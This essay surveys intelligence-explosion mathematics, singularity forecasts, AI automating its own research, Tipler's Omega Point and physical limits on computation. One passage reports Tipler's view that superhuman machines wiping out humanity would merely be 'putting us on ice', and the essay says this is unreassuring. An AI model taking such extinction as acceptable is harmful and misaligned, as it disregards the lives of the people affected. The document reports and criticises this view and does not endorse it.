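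How intelligent the machines become depends on the size of each step. If each of 100 generations is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the last is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the original. Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence keeps rising in this case too, but it levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

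Good also compared his machine with any one person, but no one person can build a modern AI system. Thousands of people at several companies design and make the chips, collect the data and run the training. A machine that outdid each of them individually might still be a worse designer than all of them together. The usual reply is that a company could run thousands of copies of the machine, which is a good reply if the company has enough chips.

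Chalmers's paper defines AI, AI+ and AI++, although a sceptical account of one of his talks, published by the IEET, a technology think tank, complained that he refused to do so. The definitions assume that mice, people and machines can all be placed on a single scale. Chalmers also offers a version of his argument that doesn't assume this. It needs only an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. Programming skill probably brings scientific skill, but he is much less sure that it would bring wisdom or happiness.

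### What the exponent decides

A simple equation shows what the two sides disagree about:

dI/dt = cI^p

I is the machine's intelligence, and the left-hand side is the speed at which it grows. The constant c sets the general pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly existing intelligence speeds up further improvement. If p is 0, a cleverer machine improves no faster than a stupid one. If p is 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the speed of improvement.

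Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year. Intelligence then grows as follows:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

With p = 0.5, growth never stops, but its percentage rate falls. With p = 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. With any p above 1, intelligence in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, 1/(c(p − 1)) years for this starting value. But growth hardly looks like an explosion if p is only slightly above 1. With p = 1.1, intelligence reaches infinity after 100 years, and after 20 years it is only about 9.3.

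The three columns are also nearly the same after five years. Anyone who measured I with an error of 10 per cent would have trouble telling them apart, even though one reaches infinity 15 years later.

Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, but world population grew for centuries roughly as this equation predicts with p close to 2. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the curve to historical estimates and, partly as a joke, announced that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Growth stopped following the curve around the 1970s as families became smaller. Sandberg argues that such models are still useful, because a curve can fit well for a long time before a factor missing from the equation changes the trend.

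Economists have a way of working out p from the details of research. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), explains how recent forecasters adapted a formula by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

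Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful thinking it does with a given amount of computing power. If AI does the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling A doubles the number of digital researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the two powers of A combine into one with exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

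Estimates of β from past research vary widely. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues reported that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. But density grew so fast over those years that β is only about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, they put it at about 3. With λ set at 1, p would be 1.8 for chips and −1 for the economy, far above and far below the dividing line. AI software has improved more like chips than like the whole economy, which is a reason to take an explosion seriously, although AI software has only a short record to judge from.

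The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how much a machine would gain by reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes one extreme, an "intelligence fizzle", in which a machine needs exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Millions of artificial John von Neumanns would then achieve only slightly more than a single one. Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to produce.

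A machine could do the equivalent of enlarging its brain or speeding up its neurons. People could do neither, and still developed agriculture, science and computers. But a person who grew up alone would invent very little. Bigger brains account for only part of the difference between people and chimpanzees, and much of it comes from knowledge that millions of people have passed on.

Results also depend on the unit of measurement. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Ord notes that a measure can even become infinite without the machine's intelligence becoming infinite. A machine that makes fewer and fewer mistakes on a fixed set of tasks will have an infinite average time between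 failures once it reaches 100 per cent accuracy.

### Delays and bottlenecks

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real AI systems come in generations, each of which takes time to design, train and test. Ord shows that if every generation takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so intelligence stays finite however large each improvement is. Intelligence can reach infinity in a finite period only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

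The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had imagined that kind of shrinking in 1985. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … never exceeds four years. But a chip factory does not run faster because its engineers think faster. Speed may not be enough either. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight.

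Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses as an illustration, shows how much a delay can matter. In December 1942 each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Doubling took this long because a small fraction of the neutrons came late, from the slow decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, but he would have had no time to respond to the faster reaction.

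AI research has fast and slow loops too. Rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds, training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips may take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements if the slow ones don't keep up. He thinks progress might speed up for a while as AI takes over the research, settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate than before, and eventually level off. Even a constant tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one.

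Computing power is a bottleneck because researchers test most ideas by training models, so a million brilliant digital researchers with few chips would spend much of their time waiting. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to try to measure how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. In one version of their analysis, researchers replaced chips easily, which would permit an intelligence explosion through better software alone. In another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, researchers hardly replaced chips at all, which would probably prevent such an explosion.

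Data may also be scarce. A program can generate and check any number of mathematics problems, but nobody can find out what a new drug does over ten years by reasoning alone. Ord adds that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with a clear way to mark the answers, so even unlimited computing power might leave a machine mediocre at tasks without one.

### How the dated forecasts have done

| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
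|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, before the end of the twentieth century | 1965 | Wrong by at least 26 years |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Open, with four years left |
| Yudkowsky: a singularity by 2021 | 1996 | Wrong, and he had already withdrawn it |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | 2005 | Both open |
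| Chalmers: human-level AI would be a surprise before about 2040 | 2010 | Open, but looks too cautious |

Vinge also made a stricter forecast in the abstract of the 1993 essay, predicting that humanity would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 was a good chatbot and plainly not superhuman, but whether the means existed by then is arguable, since today's much stronger models are in many ways its descendants. Vinge himself cited the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years.

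Good predicted the engineering more accurately than the dates. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces a passage in which he thought the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", running very many operations at once. Today's leading models are huge artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips.

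Chalmers distrusted forecasts that extrapolated from hardware, because he thought the real difficulty was finding the right software. He was partly right, since modern language models depend on a network design from 2017. But that design is fairly simple, and much of the progress since has come from running it on far more hardware. Kurzweil's attention to the price of computing power now looks more sensible than many of his critics thought. His date for human-level AI seemed wild to many researchers in 2005, but it is now a common prediction.

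Singularity forecasts whose dates have passed were too early, but some of the later ones may turn out to be about right or too late, so the record so far doesn't show that the singularity is always thirty years away. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass the best people at every intellectual activity. Machines in 2026 do so at some, including parts of mathematics, but not yet at all of them.

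### AI that works on AI

Several groups have modelled an explosion that needs no new chip factories, because AI improves only its own software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns to software research may well be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all of the work. In a companion study, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These judgements rest on uncertain exponents, and a modest change in β would alter them greatly. Ord points out that most such models treat A as efficiency, so they describe a growing number of equally able researchers rather than the more intelligent machines Good had in mind.

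AI already contributes to its own development. Ord's earliest example is from 2016, when researchers trained a neural network to find better ways of training neural networks. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had sped up a routine used in training the company's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini, so this was a complete loop in which a model shortened its successor's training. The speedup cut training time by 1 per cent, and it would take about 69 successive cuts of that size to halve it.

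AI's share of the work has grown rapidly since. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and runs a growing number of experiments. Its share of the research can't be reduced to a single percentage, and a large share would not guarantee a large gain in speed. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the whole job would be only ten times faster. Automating the last few per cent would therefore speed up the work more than automating all the rest. An explosion might begin only when people no longer have to do any of the work.

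People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Programmers have far better tools in late 2026, so the study is a poor guide to how useful AI is now, but a company's impression that AI has sped up its work is still weak evidence that it has.

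The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are better evidence that AI can have new ideas. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had relied on for years. The hypothesis was that any method of solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. According to Anthropic's own paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), one of its models found the core of a faster method with no human input.

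This has some bearing on the fizzle that Yudkowsky described, because the argument for it assumes that hard problems require exponentially more computing power, and at least one famous problem requires less than experts thought. The new method may still be far too slow for practical use, and many other problems may be as hard as they look. In November, AI systems also proved that VP ≠ VNP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the year's most important result in his field so far. It means that no machine, however intelligent, will ever find a short formula-like procedure for certain calculations.

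Mathematics is a favourable case for AI, however, because a computer can check a proof in minutes with little computing power. An idea for training a better model may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works. The proofs make it much more plausible that AI could supply the ideas for its own improvement, but they don't shorten the experiments needed to test those ideas.

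Economic statistics show no explosion. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the Second World War, and at that rate output per hour takes about 33 years to double. Kurzweil's version of the singularity should eventually raise these figures, but Good's might not do so until late, because AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce and a laboratory could build several generations of machines before people in the rest of the economy had learned to use the first.

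## From one machine to a thinking universe

A machine that outgrew the Earth could keep expanding, and some writers have imagined it becoming a single mind that fills the universe. The speed of light would delay signals within such a mind, and it would also face a shortage of energy, because usable energy eventually runs out everywhere.

### Asimov's "The Last Question"

Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) is mainly about energy. Multivac, a computer with miles of panels, adjusts and corrects itself because people are too slow to do so. In May 2061, a week after it put the whole Earth on solar power, two half-drunk technicians argue about the future. One says that humanity now has energy for ever, and the other replies that every star burns out. To settle a five-dollar bet, they ask Multivac how anyone could massively reduce the entropy of the universe. Entropy measures how far energy has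 spread out into forms that can do no more work, and it grows under the second law of thermodynamics. Multivac prints that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer.

People ask the question five more times over the next ten trillion years, each time of a more advanced machine, and get the same reply. One of these machines is a thousand feet across and serves the whole Galaxy. A later one looks like a globe two feet wide, because most of it lies in hyperspace, outside ordinary space. By then people no longer help build the computers. Each version spends a million years or more preparing a better one. This is the feedback loop that Good described nine years later, though it runs far too slowly to be an explosion.

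Humans become immortal, leave their bodies behind, merge into one mind and finally fuse with the computer, now called AC. The stars go out, and AC remains alone outside space and time with one unanswered question, how to reverse entropy. It has no more data to collect, but it finds the answer by relating all the data in every possible way. Nobody is left to hear the answer, so AC demonstrates it, beginning with the words "LET THERE BE LIGHT!"

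AC makes its discovery after it has collected all the data, so Asimov credits the discovery to reasoning rather than storage. AC is a much gentler god than Brown's machine, since it creates a universe to finish a job that a technician gave it. It is also closer to the God of Genesis, though still not the God of classical theism. Hyperspace removes the problem of distance, but the story never explains how AC gets around the second law of thermodynamics.

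### Teilhard's Omega Point

Teilhard expected human minds to converge without a computer at the centre. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, he argued that the Earth's closed surface forces a growing population together, so people exchange more and more ideas. He thought this shared layer of thought, the noosphere, would eventually converge on a single point, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. People would keep their individual personalities there, whereas the minds in Asimov's story blend until nobody can tell them apart.

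Teilhard's Omega is not a machine god, because nobody builds it. He thought it must already exist, because love draws people together and they cannot love something that is merely going to happen. Humanity would therefore meet Omega at the end of history. Mind would then leave the material planet behind, so the death of the Sun would not matter.

His main argument for this outcome was that people would stop working for progress if they believed everything would end in total death. That may be a good reason to hope for Omega, but the universe could still end that way, however discouraging people found it.

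### Turning matter into mind

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to inherit human culture and spread beyond the solar system, converting lifeless matter into mind (*Mind Children*, 1988). In *Robot* (1999), he described competing machines that keep rebuilding themselves to get more thought from each gram of matter and joule of energy. The region they occupy expands like a bubble at close to the speed of light, and computation replaces ordinary physical activity inside it.

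Kurzweil divided the history of information into six epochs, ending with a similar expansion. Atoms carry information in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third and technology in the fourth. Human and machine intelligence merge in the fifth, which begins with the singularity. In the sixth, this combined intelligence reorganises the matter around it to compute as efficiently as physics allows, and the universe "wakes up". Kurzweil answered "not yet" when asked in the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) whether God exists.

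Spreading through space may be the easier part. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, imagined a probe that carries a program with human-level intelligence and builds copies of itself from asteroids. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) calculated that with present-day rockets the copies would reach every star system in the Galaxy within 100 million years. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would need only a few million. Even the slower time is short compared with the Galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

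Growth would still slow down. A character in "The Last Question" worries that the population doubles every ten years and that people will fill a million galaxies in a thousand years. At that rate, they would need only 200 years, and they would fill all hundred billion galaxies he mentions within about 370. Without hyperspace this is impossible, because a civilisation that expands at a fixed speed occupies a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. After a million years, the next doubling takes another 260,000 years, and every later one takes longer. An intelligence explosion would therefore stop growing exponentially once it depended on new territory.

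Distance also makes it doubtful that the result would be one mind. The disc of the Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so anyone who sent a question from one edge to the other would wait about 200,000 years for an answer. Tipler concluded that nobody could govern a galaxy. Separate civilisations that occasionally heard old news of one another would be more likely than a waking universe. Kurzweil hoped that engineers might find a way round the light-speed limit, perhaps through wormholes, but nobody has detected one.

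### Dyson's endless thinking

Freeman Dyson, the physicist whose line about God ends Vinge's essay, looked for a way to keep thought going after the stars die. According to Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, he wrote his 1979 paper "Time Without End" to answer Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems.

In Dyson's scheme, a thought takes less energy at a lower temperature, and an expanding universe keeps getting colder. Suppose a mind has a billion thoughts, waits until the temperature halves, has another billion using half the energy, and so on. If the first billion take one unit of energy, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two units. The mind could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy, though it would have to hibernate for longer and longer between batches to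 get rid of its waste heat.

The line that Vinge quoted comes from a 1988 book in which Dyson did not separate mind from God. He called people the chief inlets of God currently on this planet, and thought they might grow with God or be left behind. If any mind beyond human comprehension counts as God, a machine that filled one solar system might easily qualify without knowing everything or having created anything.

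### Tipler's collapsing universe

Tipler argued that life could last forever only in a universe that ends. He told Horgan (*Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, 2024) that Dyson's paper had made him wonder whether life could also survive forever in a collapsing universe.

In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, Tipler (1989) defines life as information processing that natural selection preserves, and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, meaning it can converse like a human. He argues that life lasts forever if three conditions hold. Information processing must continue somewhere in the universe until the end of time, and the total amount of information processed there must be infinite. Memory must also grow without limit, because a computer with a finite memory would eventually repeat the same thoughts.

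Storing a bit costs a minimum amount of energy that rises with temperature, so the number of bits N that a civilisation can store obeys

N ≤ (1/(k ln 2)) ∫ (P/T) dt

where P is the power available for computing, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. N can be infinite only if the integral is. In a collapse T rises towards infinity and the time is finite, so P has to rise enormously.

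Tipler found a source for this power in the uneven way most collapsing universes shrink. They contract in two directions while stretching in the third, and the direction of stretching keeps changing. This makes radiation hotter in some directions than in others, and a machine can run on that difference, as an engine runs between a boiler and a cold condenser. The changes become faster and more violent without limit, so infinitely many fit into the finite time that remains.

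If P/T grows in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time left, each halving of t allows the same number of bits. A civilisation could store as many bits between one second and half a second before the end as between half a second and a quarter of a second. This pattern continues without limit, so a program that experienced time by counting its thoughts would never reach a last one.

The scheme depends on several physical assumptions:

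1. The universe is closed, meaning that it has a finite volume and no edge, and it eventually stops expanding and collapses.
2. The collapse leaves no event horizons, which are boundaries that signals from the other side can never cross. All the paths through space and time then end at a single point, Tipler's Omega Point.
3. The uneven collapse supplies usable energy without limit.
4. Particles or gravity can store and process information at any temperature and density, however high.
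5. Intelligent life spreads through the whole universe in time to steer the collapse.

The fifth assumption is needed because the required collapse is extremely unstable. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997; one chapter is online as *Famous Physicist Defends the Physics of OPT*), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch explains that a small error in the universe's shape would grow until computing became impossible. Life would have to keep correcting the shape by manipulating gravity throughout space. It would also face a series of deadlines, the first in about five billion years, when the Sun becomes a red giant.

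If all this worked, the collapse would give a cosmic mind the energy it needs and bring the distant parts of the universe so close together that light could cross between them infinitely often.

Nobody knows whether the fourth assumption is true. The collapse would tear every atom apart, and Deutsch admitted that a computer would need exotic states of particles and gravity that physicists could not yet confirm. Physicists expect known physics to fail at the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. In the halving example, it takes about 144 halvings to get from one second to the Planck time, and infinitely many more follow. Tipler told Horgan that almost all the computing would happen when the universe was smaller than the Planck length, the corresponding distance.

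### The end state as God

Tipler gives the end state the traditional divine attributes. Life near the end is omnipresent because it fills the universe. It becomes omnipotent when it controls all matter and energy, and omniscient when its stored information becomes infinite. The Omega Point is also transcendent, because it is mathematically a boundary of space and time, lying just outside them. On his web page *The Omega Point Theory*, he translates the name God gives Moses in the future tense, as Luther did in German, and identifies God with the Omega Point.

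Resurrection follows from the view that a person is a program. Light from everyone who ever lived converges on the end state, so machines there could recover much of the past and run exact simulations of the dead. The simulated people would feel as solid as living people do now, and the machines could give them better bodies and let their lives continue past the point where they died.

If the light carries too little information, Tipler proposes simulating every possible person with every possible memory, so that no one is missed. He estimates that a brain holds 10¹⁵ bits, which allows 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ different memories, a number with about 300 trillion digits. A computer without limits could simulate them all, but it would also produce vast numbers of people who never lived, with no way to distinguish them from those who did.

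The philosopher Antony Flew objected that a replica is not the original, and that punishing a replica for a dead man's sins would be as unfair as punishing his twin. Tipler replied that a court would not accept "it is merely a replica" from someone who had copied a word processor without paying. Flew could accept that the law treats copies of a program alike without accepting that a man about to die has reason to look forward to what his copy will experience.

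Tipler expects the machines to treat the resurrected kindly, mainly because doing so would by then take almost none of their resources. But cruelty would require equally few resources. He is relaxed about present-day AI for a related reason. He told Horgan that superhuman machines that wiped out humanity would know they could resurrect it, so they would regard the extinction as "putting us on ice until they've sorted things out". This is much less reassuring if any of the five assumptions is doubtful.

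The South African cosmologist George Ellis reviewed *The Physics of Immortality* in *Nature* in 1994. He called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" and complained that it presented what sounded like an undergraduate joke as a serious theory. The philosopher Graham Oppy, who quotes the review in *Colonising the Galaxies*, agreed that the book amounted to false advertising. The book opens by promising readers that modern physics guarantees they will live again, but 300 pages later Tipler writes that he does not yet believe in the Omega Point himself, because the only evidence for it is theoretical beauty. Oppy suspected that this beauty lay mostly in fulfilling common human wishes.

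Oppy also objected that a point cannot be a person, love anyone or create anything. His objection to omniscience is more exact. Stored information grows towards infinity as the end approaches but is finite at every moment before it, and the Omega Point is not a place or time at which anything exists. So no machine in the theory, as *Colonising the Galaxies* describes it, ever knows everything. The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, whose questions to scientists Tipler had set out to answer, was far more welcoming, though he wanted changes, including a place for the uniqueness of Jesus's resurrection.

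### The accelerating universe

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, which meant the expansion of the universe was speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as space expands. If that is right, the universe will not collapse, and the first of Tipler's assumptions is false. The second fails too, because acceleration carries distant galaxies permanently out of contact. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) therefore treats the discovery as a serious blow to the theory.

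Dyson's alternative also faced a problem. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman showed that a universe with a cosmological constant never cools below a certain temperature. Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography* (2001), put it at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Once the universe reaches that temperature, the energy needed for each thought stops falling, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. Krauss and Starkman left open one hope, computing with almost no waste of energy. In *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, Milan Ćirković and Nick Bostrom also judged the prospects for life bleak in any open universe.

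Tipler stood by the theory. In a reply that Finney (2000) quoted on a mailing list, he wrote that the known laws of physics left him no choice. He had originally assumed that life would survive and worked out what this required. Now he claimed to prove that it would, starting from unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the present state of the universe always contains enough information to reconstruct the past.

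The proof in Tipler's 2001 paper begins with Stephen Hawking's argument that a black hole slowly evaporates and destroys the information inside it. Unitarity, a principle of quantum mechanics, forbids this loss of information, so the universe must collapse before any black hole finishes evaporating. The second law of thermodynamics then rules out event horizons near the end. A collapse without horizons is so improbable that intelligent life must be steering it, and must therefore survive to the end.

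Most specialists would reject the first step. Hawking himself conceded in 2004 that black holes do not destroy information, and calculations since 2019 suggest that it escapes in their radiation. If so, black holes can evaporate completely without violating unitarity, and the universe does not have to end. Tipler reports that the astronomer Martin Rees raised a similar objection at a conference. Even if the premises did conflict with an expanding universe, it would be more likely that one of them is wrong than that eternal life is guaranteed.

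Tipler also needed something to stop the expansion of the universe from accelerating. In his 2007 account, it accelerates because the universe contains more matter than antimatter. He expects future civilisations to convert matter entirely into energy, because hydrogen fusion in the Sun releases only 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass. As the matter disappeared, the acceleration would stop and gravity would pull everything back together. But travellers from Earth could never get beyond about ten billion light years, so he infers that other civilisations must exist farther away to convert the rest.

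Tipler relies on a kind of quantum tunnelling that standard particle physics allows, but it is so rare at low temperatures that physicists would not expect a single case in the visible universe today. His plan also requires civilisations that cannot contact one another to carry out the same project. Krauss, reviewing Tipler's *The Physics of Christianity* (2007), advised readers who wanted scientific support for their faith to find a book with better science or better theology.

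In his 2024 interview with Horgan, Tipler admitted that most of his predictions had been wrong, because he had expected the acceleration to come during the collapse. He called this "the worst mistake of my life". His 1994 book also predicted that the Higgs boson, then undiscovered, would have a mass of about 220 billion electronvolts, but in 2012 it turned out to be 125 billion. He now says that an experiment funded by the investor Peter Thiel detects a signal he predicted in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Such a signal would at best be evidence about how the universe began, and would not show that it will collapse.

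In 1997 Deutsch thought Tipler's theological claims exaggerated but defended the cosmology. He started from what he calls the Turing principle, that a computer able to simulate any physically possible environment is itself physically possible. Such a computer needs unlimited memory and time, and only an omega-point universe seemed to provide them, so he inferred that ours must be one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he accepted that observations had ruled this out. He suggested that people might instead learn to draw energy from whatever is accelerating the universe's expansion, and think forever at a slower and slower pace.

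In November 2025 a team led from Yonsei University in Seoul questioned the acceleration itself. The team corrected the supernova measurements for the ages of the stars that exploded, and argued that the expansion is already slowing. Other cosmologists dispute the correction. If the team is right, a collapse becomes possible again. But an ordinary collapse has event horizons, and somebody would still have to fill the universe and steer its collapse.

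## How close a machine could come to divine attributes

Tipler's machine would need an infinite computation to be all-knowing, which the universe probably doesn't allow. A finite machine could still know and do far more than people can. Mathematicians have proved some of the limits it would face, so no invention could remove them. Other limits follow from the known laws of physics and hold unless those laws are wrong. Experts assume a few more without proof, because they have searched for decades without finding a way around them.

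### Turing and the halting problem

An all-knowing machine would have to answer every question that has a definite answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer can do this even for questions about computer programs. His version concerned machines that print digits endlessly. Later writers turned it into the halting problem, which is to find out whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. The answer can be very hard to find. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem will never stop, because there isn't one, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that.

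The argument runs:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a program, H, that solves the halting problem. H takes the text of any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether the program would stop on that input.
2. A programmer uses H to build another program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
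3. D then does the opposite. If H reports that the program stops, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that it runs for ever, D stops.
4. The programmer gives D its own text. If H reports that D stops, D runs for ever. If H reports that D runs for ever, D stops.

H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. A faster computer would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on speed.

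No single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine could still give the right answer for an enormous number of programs, and in principle for any program with limited memory. A program with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states, so if it is still running after 2^n steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But even 500 bits, enough for about sixty letters of text, allow more than 10^150 states.

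### Machines inside the universe they study

In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2007) found a similar limit for any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers. He describes a device by two functions on the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. The setup function gives the device's configuration, including the yes-or-no question it is working on, and the conclusion function gives its answer. A device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

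For every device, there is a yes-or-no question that it cannot answer correctly. The simplest example is whether its own answer will be "no", since either answer would be wrong.

Wolpert shows how to turn this into what looks like an ordinary question about physics. In some states of the universe, a computer displays "yes" at noon, and the laws of physics determine the set of states these would become by midnight. In the morning, someone asks the computer whether the universe at midnight will be outside that set. If it displays "yes" at noon, the universe will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. The computer fails even if a programmer has stored the correct answer in it beforehand.

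In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Wolpert's proof rules out such an intellect within the universe, even if the universe is deterministic.

He also proved that two machines cannot both know everything about each other if people can set up each one independently of the other. Suppose someone sets machine A to answer whether B will say "yes", and someone else sets B to answer whether A will say "no". To be right, A must give the same answer as B, and B must give the opposite answer to A. Both setups can occur together, but the two answers cannot be both the same and opposite. At least one machine must be wrong, so the two can't both be all-knowing.

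*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) proves that the same limits hold for computers more powerful than any Turing machine and for signals faster than light. The limits depend only on the device being inside the universe it is asked about. In classical theism, God is not inside the universe, so the proof does not apply to God.

Wolpert accepts that these limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. A machine that failed only on questions about its own answers would seem all-knowing to nearly everyone who used it.

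### Chaos and prediction

Wolpert's unanswerable questions are contrived, but chaos also limits forecasts that people would very much like to have. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, a starting error e becomes e × 2^(t/2) after t days. Suppose that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a size L. That happens after

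t = 2 log₂(L/e) days.

Making the measurements a thousand times as accurate adds 2 log₂ 1000, or about 20 days, to a weather forecast, and making them a million times as accurate adds about 40. To forecast an extra year ahead, a machine would need measurements about 10^55 times as accurate. No instrument could provide them, because air consists of jostling molecules and doesn't have a temperature that exact.

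The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to them. Each improvement in measurement would therefore extend forecasts by less than the one before. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that reducing starting errors to a tenth of today's size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics and polar regions to about 15 days.

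In their own experiment, the researchers adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind had trained on past weather, to bring its forecasts closer to what had later happened. The adjusted forecasts were still useful after 33 days, more than twice the usual limit, but nobody could have issued them in advance, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. The same starting conditions gave smaller gains in a second model, Pangu-Weather, which suggests that some of the adjustments were only correcting GraphCast's faults.

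Such models may also be easier to predict than the atmosphere. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, the "butterfly effect" that limits real forecasts.

Some systems are less chaotic. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the planets' predicted orbits take millions of years to grow much. A machine could also avoid some forecasting by controlling things directly, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting its air currents.

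### Energy, speed and distance

An all-powerful machine would need unlimited computing power, but energy limits how fast any computer can run. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram could possibly be. To change a 0 into a 1, a physical system has to move from one state to a clearly different one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which gets shorter as the system's energy rises. The result is

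operations per second ≤ 2E/(πħ)

where E is the energy and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, so the computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Adding more processors doesn't raise this total, because each then gets less energy and runs more slowly.

Nobody knows how to build such a computer. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary laptop is in the mass of its particles, and a kilogram of matter contains about as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb releases.

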